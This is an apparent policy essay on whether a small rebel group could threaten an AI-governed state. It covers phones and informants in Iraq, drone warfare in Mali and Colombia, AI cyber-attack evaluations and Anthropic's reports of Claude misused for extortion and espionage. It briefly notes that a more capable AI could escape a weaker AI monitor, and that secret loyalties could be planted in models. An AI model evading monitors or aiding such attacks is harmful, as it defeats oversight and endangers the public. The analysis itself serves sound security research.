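Mobile phones are a better guide to armed rebellion, because they spread through several countries during wars. They help both sides, since rebels can use them to coordinate, while the army can listen in and civilians can report what they see. Insurgents have disagreed about which side benefits. Shapiro and Siegel describe in *Coordination and security* how insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while insurgents in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain theirs.

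At the start of 2004, less than a tenth of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile coverage. Five years later, one company, Zain, had more than ten million subscribers. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) compared the growth of Zain's network with 168,730 insurgent attacks on Iraqi and coalition forces. The exact month a tower opened was partly a matter of chance, because problems unrelated to the fighting, such as disputes over land ownership, often delayed construction.

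The first comparison covered 63 districts month by month. When a district gained about two more towers than usual, insurgents carried out about 10 per cent fewer attacks there the following month. The effect faded after about two months.

The second comparison covered the few kilometres around each of 1,859 towers, for 120 days before and after engineers switched it on. Where a tower brought a signal to places that had lacked one, attacks fell by about 40 per cent of their average level. Where it only strengthened an existing signal, there was no such fall. This is good evidence that phone access reduced the attacks, because if the company had just been good at guessing where violence was about to decline, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower.

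Phones likely hurt the insurgents for two reasons. Soldiers could intercept calls and track phones, which helped American forces find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Residents could also report a hidden bomb from home, without a neighbour seeing them talk to a soldier. Armies keep records of both secret, so Shapiro and Weidmann had to test these explanations indirectly. Tracking a commander's phone leads to raids over a wide area, so it should reduce violence across the district, but no more near a new tower than elsewhere. Tips from residents should also reduce violence in their own neighbourhood.

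Attacks fell at both levels, most of all in Sunni areas, where insurgents could most easily punish informers. Shapiro and Weidmann cautiously conclude that phones reduced violence mainly by making it safer to inform. A new tower cost $50,000 to $200,000, which is very cheap for an effect of that size.

They explain this with a model in which each civilian decides whether to inform on the rebels by weighing their political sympathies, the services the government provides, the harm the rebels do and the danger of retaliation. The rebels can increase their attacks only until the typical civilian would rather report them. If informing becomes safer, civilians will report the rebels at a lower level of violence, so the rebels have to attack less or risk exposure. The same happens if the state harms fewer bystanders for a given amount of military activity.

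### Why phones had the opposite effect in Africa

Mobile phones seem to have increased violence in Africa. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. They compared squares with and without a mobile signal, adjusting for wealth, population, earlier conflict and distance from the capital, and followed them over three years. They also used differences in how well countries regulated their phone markets, which affect coverage but should have little direct effect on rebels. In 2007, 37 per cent of the squares had a signal, and in 2008, 3.3 per cent had at least one deadly event in an organised conflict.

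All three methods linked phones to more violence. According to Shapiro and Weidmann's summary, new phone coverage raised the chance of a recorded conflict event in the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, a large increase given that the average chance is 3.3 per cent. Pierskalla and Hollenbach think phones help rebel commanders check that scattered fighters are doing their share, and help separate groups coordinate when they move. In many of these areas people had no other way to talk over long distances, so the rebels gained a great deal.

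Some of this effect may come from how journalists report violence. They may be more likely to hear about attacks in places with phones, and they often give an attack's location as the nearest large town, where companies build networks first. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that their data include only deadly events, which reporters seldom miss, and that the effect was weaker far from the capital, where better reporting should have mattered most. Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that reporting explains the whole result but think the true effect is probably much smaller. Bailard (2015) repeated the analysis for ethnic groups instead of squares on a map and found only mixed support for two possible explanations of how phones affect conflict.

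Both findings could be right. Shapiro and Weidmann point out that many African governments lacked the means to act on information, whereas American and Iraqi forces could raid a house soon after a tip. A state with ten million AI copies and an army of machines could follow up every tip. In this respect it would be closer to Iraq, and better communications would probably hurt the rebels more than they helped.

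But people must still be willing to call. In their review of research on informing, Shaver and Shapiro (2017) describe a study of Iraq in which insurgent violence rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them, as we would expect if people withhold information from whichever side has hurt them. In Afghanistan, people who said international forces had harmed them supported those forces less and the Taliban more. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Shaver and Shapiro also cite contrary evidence from the war in Chechnya.

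This adds to the harm done by false alarms. If the state arrested 100,000 innocent people to catch 990 plotters, their relatives and neighbours might stop reporting what they saw, and the state would lose evidence that could correct its software. Lyall and Wilson think that mechanised armies lost touch with the population because soldiers drove past people, and a state that relied on cameras could lose touch in a similar way.

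### Whom the state would probably miss

Large groups are the easiest to find, because any member might talk. If each of three hundred rebels had a 1 per cent chance of informing on the others in a given year, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them did. For a group of five, the chance would be only about 5 per cent. Someone who works alone has no accomplices to meet or be betrayed by, and may send no suspicious messages. If an AI assistant replaced several accomplices, there would therefore be fewer people who might go to the police.

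Lone attackers have usually been less dangerous than organised groups, and a worried relative or an unusual purchase could still alert the state to them. But Bostrom's argument for near-total surveillance depends on weapons that make one or two people as dangerous as an army, and software that is good at finding conspiracies could be much worse at finding people who act alone or in pairs.

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the recipient can read it, would also limit what the state learned. The state might still see who contacted whom, but it would learn little from that about whether two cousins were discussing a wedding or an attack. It could ban private encryption, but banks, hospitals and the state's own systems need encryption to protect themselves from criminals and foreign spies. A microphone in every room, or the device that Bostrom imagines everyone wearing, would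 record people's words before they could be encrypted. According to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article about his paper, the device would encrypt its recordings before sending them. This would protect citizens from eavesdropping criminals but not from the government, which would have to read the recordings to use them.

Surveillance also depends on who controls the territory. Shapiro and Weidmann note that local Taliban commanders often made Afghanistan's largest phone company switch its towers on or off. The three hundred rebels live in a poor border province, where the state probably has fewer cameras than in the capital and residents may fear the rebels more than the police. The state could watch the province from the air, but it would learn more about people's movements than their intentions. If the rebels crossed the border, the state would depend on its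 neighbour's police or its own spies.

Forethought also points out that a loyal AI watching other AI systems may fail to see the purpose of what a much more capable one is doing. The state should have little trouble understanding rebels' AI that is weaker than its own, but it might not understand a better system supplied by a foreign patron.

### When officials misuse the system

Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition had similar effects on protests, threats and demands (including requests for material aid and policy changes) when they examined each separately. The Chinese government used the technology to control political activity that many democracies would permit.

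In a democracy, an individual official might use the system to follow a former partner or a political rival. AI systems loyal to a constitution could refuse such requests and record every search so that a court could examine it, but a ruler whose AI was loyal to them personally could treat any opponent as a plotter.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* led to a debate about whether Bostrom thinks universal surveillance is worth this danger. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom calls it necessary only under a particular assumption, such as that a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. Bostrom also writes that the case for surveillance is about as strong as his hypothesis is probable. A government that saw a one in ten chance of such weapons appearing would have a much weaker reason to watch everyone than one that had already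 seen such a weapon used. Brewer (2022) weighed the costs and benefits in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* and concluded that real-time surveillance of the whole world is not currently a good idea.

Misuse of the surveillance system could endanger the rulers too. The people who run it know what it can detect, and some of them could remove a name from the list of suspects. A security chief planning a coup would have this access, unlike the three hundred rebels. He could also use the system to learn which officers were unhappy with the president, and approach them first.

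## What armed groups with cheap drones have achieved

Rebels who escape surveillance still need a way to hurt the state, and since 2023 many have used small commercial drones. Mali is the best test so far. A military government that took power in coups in 2020 and 2021 is fighting an insurgency there with help from Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under Russia's defence ministry. Its two main opponents are the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led movement that wants an independent state in the north, and JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, an alliance that four jihadist groups formed in 2017.

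### From two failed bombs to twenty-five drones

In JNIM's first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, the drone dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 the group had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters investigation that used figures from the conflict monitor ACLED. Attacks by the FLA and its predecessors bring the total to 235. Boursorama's French version adds that JNIM made 81 of its attacks in 2025 and 96 in 2026 up to October, or about one every three days.

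The FLA attacks less often but has improved faster. In February 2025 it used a drone to bring down an army helicopter at Tessalit, according to defenceWeb's *Malian insurgents attack with drones*. In June 2025 it attacked a convoy of Malian and Russian vehicles, and its own footage shows drones hitting two trucks. On 11 March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport, the first attack of that size by an armed group in the region. The FLA claims to have struck Malian and Russian forces seven times that month, but the group is the only source for that count.

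A Russian missile system reportedly shot down twelve of the drones at Gao, and satellite pictures from the next day showed no major damage. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, studied this attack and 244 other drone incidents in West Africa and Cameroon for a Moroccan think tank. They found that even the landmark attacks often did minimal harm and mainly demonstrated the group's skill.

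A drone costs a few hundred dollars, but training a good pilot takes a long time. Using Ukrainian training records, Lyammouri and Milnes estimated that the Gao attack required about 8,600 hours of training for 18 pilots, 180 practice drones and a wider team of about 54 people. That is nearly 480 hours per pilot, or twelve weeks of full-time work. At $500 each, the practice drones and the 25 used in the attack would have cost about $100,000. The three hundred rebels in the imaginary country could afford that, but they would have to spare roughly a fifth of their people. The estimate adjusts records from a different war for local conditions, so the FLA may have needed more or less.

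### The offensive of April 2026

On 25 April 2026 the two groups attacked the capital, Bamako, and several other towns and bases at once. The Insider's *Mali's defense minister killed, Russian forces confirm withdrawal from northern town* quoted an expert who called the attacks the largest since 2012 and said hundreds of fighters took part. Tuareg rebels openly confirmed for the first time that they were fighting alongside jihadists. A suicide bombing killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, at his home. Hospital officials counted at least 23 dead that weekend, according to Infostart's *Elesett a bamakói repülőter* (2026), though this early count may well have been too low.

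The FLA also announced that it had taken Kidal, a northern town that separatists had held for about a decade until the army and its Russian allies recaptured it in 2023. Pro-Russian sources denied this at first, but Africa Corps then confirmed that it was leaving and called the withdrawal a joint decision with Mali, according to Mint's *Russia Bet Backfires for Mali as Rebels Retake Key Desert Town*. Within a week, Malian and Russian troops had also abandoned their camp at Tessalit, before any rebels arrived. By June the troops held only two camps in the region, according to allAfrica's *Frémissements opérationnels dans la région de Kidal* (2026).

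Reports disagree about how much of this the drones achieved. ČT24's *Užívání dronů se šíří napříč bojišti*, from Czech public television, says that drones forced the Russians out of Kidal. Corey-Boulet and colleagues make the more modest claim that drones were a major factor in the rebels' resurgence. Drones certainly took part. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic version of the Reuters investigation, Reuters verified videos of strikes aimed at eight Russians on a rooftop and seven Malians in and around a nearby building at an airport in central Mali. But the footage the FLA released from Kidal shows only four drone strikes. There were probably others, but the FLA publishes its successes, so it has little reason to hide many of them.

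Other causes seem to have mattered more. The attacks surprised the army, and the two groups had joined forces. The Russians then negotiated their own departure from Kidal and abandoned the Malian soldiers there. Mbaye (2026), in the opinion column *Anatomie d'un mensonge*, and an analyst quoted by Mint both complain about this. The government also accused some soldiers and politicians of helping the attackers, and arrested several people. The accusations may be true, but the government had an obvious motive to blame traitors after losing the town.

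Tuareg rebels and their allies took Kidal and the rest of northern Mali in 2012 without armed drones, so drones cannot have been essential. But the army did not yet have its Turkish drones or Russian fighters beside it, and cheap drones may have helped to cancel the advantage it has bought since then. They also let rebels watch the army's movements. ADF, a magazine published by the American military's Africa Command, reports that 41 per cent of armed groups' drone uses in the region are attacks, 22 per cent are intelligence-gathering, and the rest combine the two.

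The worst disruption in Mali was caused by a fuel blockade, which came closer to substantial damage than any drone attack there has. JNIM began blocking the fuel convoys that supply Bamako in September 2025, mainly with fighters on the roads, and in late October the government closed every school and university in the country for two weeks.

### How the practice spread

Armed groups in Africa began using drones around 2020, mostly for observation and propaganda, according to Lawfare. ČT24 reports that non-state forces now use them in 17 African countries and that 40 African governments have bought combat drones. *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, April 2025) gave an earlier count of nine countries with such groups, though the two counts may define drone use differently. *Drones: A Propaganda Tool for Africa's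 Armed Groups?* (Karen Allen, 2025) puts the number of armed groups using drones worldwide at 57.

In October 2026 the US defence department's Africa Center published *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, in which Nate Allen (2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that governments need several layers of defence in response. He told Czech television that rebels can now attack well-guarded targets they could not reach before.

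ČT24 also reports a steep rise in drone warfare across Africa. Three years ago, warring sides used drones in about 300 recorded cases, killing some 700 people. In 2026 they have done so more than 1,600 times, killing more than 9,000. But these figures include drone use by governments and large armies, such as those fighting in Sudan. JNIM's 96 attacks would be about 6 per cent of the 2026 total, so the increase in deaths is weak evidence of what small groups with cheap drones have achieved.

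Outsiders trained several of these groups. The FLA's spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its members for 30 days outside Mali in 2023, and that its drone unit made its first attack about ten months later. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region, and the reporters could not find out who gave the course. United Nations experts say that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to share drone skills with its West African branches. Former fighters in Nigeria also told the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, about outside trainers (Adebayo, 2025, *Lake Chad Basin Islamist insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones*).

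Skills also spread between neighbouring groups. A former Malian colonel with extensive knowledge of drones left the FLA for JNIM in 2024, and JNIM's drone attacks increased afterwards. Lyammouri and Milnes found that a new capability now sometimes spreads from one group to another in as little as two months. In each of these cases, the groups learned from people. An AI tutor might have replaced some of the 30-day course, but the pilots would still have needed hundreds of hours of practice.

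### Colombia's many attacks and few losses

Colombia is much richer than Mali and has a stronger army and civil service. In nine months of 2026, armed groups there carried out the 318 drone attacks already mentioned, more than ACLED recorded for JNIM and the FLA together in over three years. The two counts may use different definitions, but the difference is large. No Colombian city has fallen, so many drone attacks are evidently not enough to take territory from a functioning state.

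Most Colombian armed groups fight over drug routes, illegal mines and the people who live near them, and few could hope to capture a city. Mali's rebels, by contrast, had hundreds of fighters ready to occupy a town once its defenders left. Colombia is therefore good evidence that a stronger state can withstand frequent drone attacks, but weaker evidence that such a state could resist a rebellion using drones to support a large ground force.

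The quality of Colombia's defences is also disputed. Global Voices (2026), an international network of writers, says the government has been building a national anti-drone shield of sensors, jammers and other countermeasures since 2025. The present defence minister says nobody financed it. If that is true, simpler equipment must have done the jamming reported in 2025.

### What defences have done

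The Sahel's armies rarely defended themselves against drones. In the 245 incidents Lyammouri and Milnes examined, from September 2023 to July 2026, the defenders used jamming, interceptors or missiles in only ten. They shot at the drones with ordinary weapons in another 18, only five of which ended in a confirmed hit. The commander of the multinational force around Lake Chad acknowledged in January 2025 that his troops lacked jammers and other counter-drone equipment.

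Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot. One Malian base that the FLA attacked in April 2026 reportedly had jamming, but both drones reached their target, and one exploded. The FLA probably used a newer kind of drone that jamming doesn't affect. It acquired these drones little more than a year after they first appeared in Ukraine, according to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article.

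Even a few drones that jamming can't stop would weaken a defence that relied on it. If jamming had not worked on one in ten of the drones that Colombia detected in 2025, and nothing else had stopped those, about 1,220 would have got through instead of about 360.

Lyammouri and Milnes estimated the benefit of better equipment by simulating a year of attacks ten thousand times for each combination of site, defence and level of threat. A defence that combined several kinds of sensor, jammer and interceptor reduced expected losses by 48 to 89 per cent, depending on the site. It stopped about 90 per cent of ordinary drones but only 51 per cent of those that jamming doesn't affect. These results depend heavily on assumptions, because the real attacks were almost all on undefended sites.

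The head of The Sentry, an investigative organisation, told Reuters that "the economics favour the attacker" because cheap weapons can threaten equipment worth millions. That is true of a single attack, but a government deciding whether to buy a defence should compare its price with the losses it would prevent. Lyammouri and Milnes give $2 million as the kind of sum a planner might consider for one site. Suppose an undefended base would lose a $5 million aircraft every two years, and a $2 million defence would halve that loss. The defence would save $1.25 million a year and pay for itself in less than two years, even if every drone it stopped cost only $500.

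But the government has to protect many sites, while the rebels can choose which to attack. Protecting a hundred sites at $2 million each would cost $200 million, before wages and repairs. That is 0.02 per cent of the imaginary country's annual output, but roughly 0.8 per cent of Mali's.

### Governments that recovered

The Malian army returned to Kidal on 6 October 2026, a little over five months after losing it. allAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026) reported that about 120 vehicles carrying soldiers, Russians and allied Tuareg fighters drove in without resistance. The FLA had left a few hours earlier, blaming air strikes by the army and Africa Corps and calling the withdrawal temporary. So the state's aircraft and larger drones still mattered a great deal, even though cheap drones had ended its monopoly on air power.

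Kidal was almost empty when the army retook it. One man who had just left said that fewer than a hundred civilians remained. An analyst quoted in allAfrica's *Junta Forces Retake Strategic Town of Kidal* (2026) called the recapture symbolic rather than decisive. The army was still suffering heavy losses elsewhere. An ambush in July killed at least 50 soldiers, and jihadists killed at least 100 at a camp in September.

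Better drones have helped some other governments more. In 2020 Libya's recognised government used Turkish drones to help drive back an army that was attacking the capital. In late 2021 Tigrayan rebels came within about 65 miles of Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, before the government's drones helped repel them. In both wars the attackers were advancing in large, exposed formations, according to *Foreign Affairs*, as summarised by Dnes.bg. Small groups that scatter after an attack are much harder to hit, so drones may not help governments much against an insurgency like JNIM's.

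Myanmar is a closer comparison, because the rebels there used cheap drones extensively and had an early lead in them. From October 2023 they captured a series of towns and bases from the military government. The army responded with conscription and large numbers of Chinese-made drones and jammers, and during 2025 it retook several towns in the north-east. Some of its recovery came from Chinese pressure on the rebels, and one group handed back the city of Lashio in April 2025 after China intervened. The army has still not won the war, but the rebels have lost their early advantage in drones.

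Armies without good anti-drone equipment can also win individual battles. In October 2025, Islamic State's West African branch used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian positions. According to ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), the attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base, but Nigerian troops drove them off, killing 50.

### How much of this was AI

Human pilots seem to have flown nearly all of these drones. Lyammouri and Milnes call the Gao attack a "swarm", by which they mean only a large coordinated launch. They note that it would not meet stricter definitions, which require drones to steer themselves and communicate with one another. The FLA used 18 pilots for 25 drones. Global Voices says that the drones used by Colombian armed groups contain no AI.

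Nobody has clearly documented an autonomous attack by an armed group in the conflicts described here, but the evidence does not rule one out. Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA pilots adjusting the "lock" on a moving target, which could mean that software was helping to track it, although they credit the pilots' skill. Videos of strikes don't show whether a person or a program was steering in the last few seconds. The best-known report of autonomous weapons in Africa concerns forces allied to Libya's recognised government. United Nations experts wrote in 2021 that these forces had used Turkish drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but the experts did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target.

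Armed groups also use AI for other work. A July 2026 study, cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's report on Islamic State's Nigerian branch, found that militants in Nigeria had "institutionalised" AI and used it for purposes ranging from battlefield strategy to explosives. But a group can use AI regularly and gain little from it. A later study described in the same report, based on 17 interviews with former fighters, security officers and others, found that Islamic State's training, money and media support give the branch an edge over its rival Boko Haram. The record in Africa and Colombia therefore shows what armed groups can do with cheap hardware and good training, but it provides very little evidence of how much AI helps them.

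### What an AI-governed state would face

Much of what went wrong in Mali would be unlikely in the imaginary country. A garrison of loyal machines would not negotiate its way out of a besieged town, and a state with ten million AI copies would probably not leave 235 of 245 drone attacks without a dedicated response.

The rebels would also struggle to do substantial damage by killing people directly with drones. Their million dollars would buy 2,000 drones at $500 each. At Colombia's rate of less than one death for every ten attacks, those drones would kill fewer than 200 people. ČT24's figures for Africa, which include large military drones armed with missiles, imply more than five deaths per recorded use. At that rate, about 360 attacks would kill 2,000 people, but rebels with a million dollars could not buy large military drones in such numbers. The rate for small drones is probably much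 closer to Colombia's, unless the rebels attacked unprotected crowds.

AI guidance would remove one of the main limits on such groups, because rebels could skip most of the 8,600 hours of training behind an attack like the one at Gao. A drone that steered itself would also need no radio link to a pilot, so jamming would be much less effective. The state would have to detect the drones and physically stop them, which costs more than jamming. Its own AI would help, since it could control many interceptors at once and react faster than human crews.

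Armed groups with better guidance software would still need more drones. Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of equipment, more than a lack of skill, now keeps the Sahel's armed groups from doing greater damage. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and no rebel group could come close to that number without factories or a government's support. A foreign government could send the three hundred guidance software over the internet, but it would still have to get the drones across the border.

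## Cyber attacks, data centres and reliance on one AI system

The three hundred rebels would need someone to carry drones across the border to them, but they could attack the state's computers from anywhere. An AI-governed state may be more exposed to cyber attacks than to any other kind, because its army, police and public services run on software that needs a limited number of large computing sites. Finnveden and colleagues named cybersecurity as the main uncertainty in their argument that an institution could remain stable.

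Criminals have already done serious harm to a country of about five million people through cyber attacks, apparently without AI. In April 2022 Conti, a gang that locked its victims' files and demanded money to release them, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. The country lost its main tax and customs systems for weeks, and in May its new president declared a national emergency. Conti announced that it meant to overthrow the government but came nowhere near doing so, and the government refused to pay.

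Costa Rica's officials could go back to paper forms, and its police did not need the tax system to make arrests. In the imaginary country, the same AI might handle both taxes and policing, and few people might remember how to do either without it. Taking control of that AI could do far more damage than stopping it, because the attacker could then direct the state's machines. But this would take much more skill than locking files, and the state would presumably guard against it more carefully than against anything else.

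### What AI can do in simulated attacks

AISI measures how well models can attack simulated networks. In one test, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

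A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, some of that difference could be luck. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, centred on computers that control industrial equipment, which no model had completed before.

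These attacks were easier than real ones because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Open-weight models have done less well. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until about step 11 and then stalled. In July 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot then released the model's weights. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least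 one success. On a real network, though, each failure would give the defenders a chance to notice the attack, so repeated attempts help attackers most against networks that nobody is monitoring.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called this a rapid advance since April. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, the rebels' million dollars would pay for nearly six thousand runs.

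However, the rebels could not simply buy this service, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to alarms, and it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or get past a capable security team.

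Even so, the NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, and it expects open models with comparable skills during 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* noted that the simulated network may even have been more secure than many real ones.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success at evading detection was almost the same, at 52 per cent compared with 51. If models keep getting better at breaking in without getting better at hiding, a state with the resources to monitor its own networks closely will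 have an advantage.

### Attacks on real victims

Most evidence of AI use in real attacks comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic thought that one person had done the work of a criminal team. The theft and extortion harmed the victims, but far less than the harm to Costa Rica.

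In another case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers used a commercial model rather than a secret government one, but the case is weaker evidence about rebels because Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Such a group has money, trained staff and protection from arrest.

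A year later, on 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion and took a range of services offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have helped the attackers, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautioned that this had not been confirmed forensically. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reported that six days after the attack, the online platform for universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, was working again, but online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down.

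The government has not said who was responsible, so this may not have been the work of criminals or rebels. Payments continued throughout, and people could still telephone or visit an office. The department caused at least some of the disruption itself by disconnecting services while it investigated. That is usually sensible, but a state could not so easily disconnect a system that also ran its police and army.

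The NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which interrupted services. AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known weaknesses, and AI gave the attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and judged 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, but thinks hostile states will probably carry them out.

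Rebels may benefit from AI more than governments do, because they start with less skill. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that terrorists who attack computers have sometimes had money but usually lacked technical ability. He also mentions the common view that the effects of cyberattacks have been small and reversible. Costa Rica's tax system came back, for example, whereas a bombed building has to be rebuilt. But most countries in the past could do much of their work without computers, so their experience may be a poor guide to a country that can't.

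### Finding and repairing flaws first

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would affect each. He found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. Two of the arguments, that attackers need only one success and that they have to get through every defence, seem to contradict each other. Which one applies depends on what the attackers want. Rebels who would be content to stop any public service can pick the worst-protected one, but those who need to disable the army's command system must get through every layer that protects it.

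An AI-governed state would have some unusual advantages in defending against cyber attacks. Lohn lists bureaucracy among defenders' handicaps, but AI officials could approve a repair in seconds. He also notes that disloyal employees can do great damage with little skill because they already have access, and this state would have fewer human employees. It would design its own networks and could assign thousands of AI copies to watch them day and night.

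The state's better AI should also find most flaws before the rebels' AI does, but the state must then repair them, which can take far longer. Suppose the state finds a flaw in a million of its computers five months before the rebels do. It repairs 95 per cent of the computers in a day and another 4 per cent within a month. The remaining 10,000 are old machines that it can only replace, at a steady rate over two years. When the rebels find the flaw, the state will have fixed more than 99 per cent of the computers, but about 8,000 will still have the flaw.

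Those 8,000 may matter more than the rest. The NCSC says that energy and other essential services depend on old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. It advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, and to disconnect any old system that they cannot repair or monitor properly. But a disconnected pumping station needs someone on site to run it, and an AI-governed state might have dismissed the people who knew how. The state could keep a few of these workers, or build machines to do the work on site, for much less than losing the water supply would cost.

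Repairing everything within hours is risky too, because a repair can be faulty. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, or fewer than 1 per cent of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

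A state can limit this danger by installing each update on a few computers first and waiting to see whether they crash. But during the wait, attackers can use the flaw the update is meant to fix against the other computers. AI might shorten the delay by testing the update on thousands of simulated computers, although a simulation could omit the detail that causes the crash.

### One model in every agency

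The computers that crashed in 2024 belonged to separate organisations around the world, but they failed together because they ran the same program. Keeping many copies of a program helps if there is a fire in one building, but it does not protect against a flaw that all the copies share.

Suppose the imaginary state has twenty agencies, and the AI in each agency has a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure that disables it. If the agencies use twenty unrelated systems, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one agency is disabled each year, and practically no chance that they all are. If they all use the same model, and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance of any failure drops to 1 per cent, but that failure disables all twenty. On average, the state loses 0.2 agencies a year either way. Unrelated systems are much safer, because if only the tax office fails, the other nineteen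 agencies can keep order and help restore it.

Attackers can look for such shared failures. The Korea Times reported a recent case in which hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use, and several British meat suppliers found that their fridges had warmed up overnight.

An AI model can also have flaws that aren't programming errors. If it wrongly accepted one kind of forged document, for example, it would accept that forgery at every border post, bank and barracks. Human guards make different mistakes from one another, so a forger who fools one may be caught by the next. Rebels with ten copies of an old model might take months to find such a flaw in the state's model, but they wouldn't have to find a new one for each site.

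Using different models in different agencies would limit the damage from any one flaw and make it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty in all of them. But it would also give the state more to defend. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, ten units of effort let the state find all ten flaws in a single system. If it uses five unrelated systems with ten flaws each, it can spend only two units on each and misses eight flaws in each. Rebels who spent one unit on one of these systems would find, on average, 0.8 flaws the state had missed, instead of none.

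Diversity therefore makes small breaches more likely and a total failure less likely. A state that mainly feared collapse should accept this trade-off, especially if it was rich enough to put more effort into all five systems. It could give the army, the police and the power grid separate models, and have each model monitor the others for signs of trouble. But the models may be less independent than they look, because AI companies train them on much of the same text. Researchers have found that different models often make the same mistakes. A country of fifty million might also struggle to buy or build five frontier models, since few organisations can make even one.

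A simpler precaution is to keep a way of governing without the AI. When the British department disconnected its online services, its staff could still answer the telephone. The imaginary state could pay some people to practise running power stations and hospitals by hand, and keep an older, unrelated AI system in reserve. But these workers could refuse orders, so a dictator who had replaced his officials because he saw them as a threat might not want to depend on people again. A constitutional government would have less reason to fear them.

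### Damage to data centres

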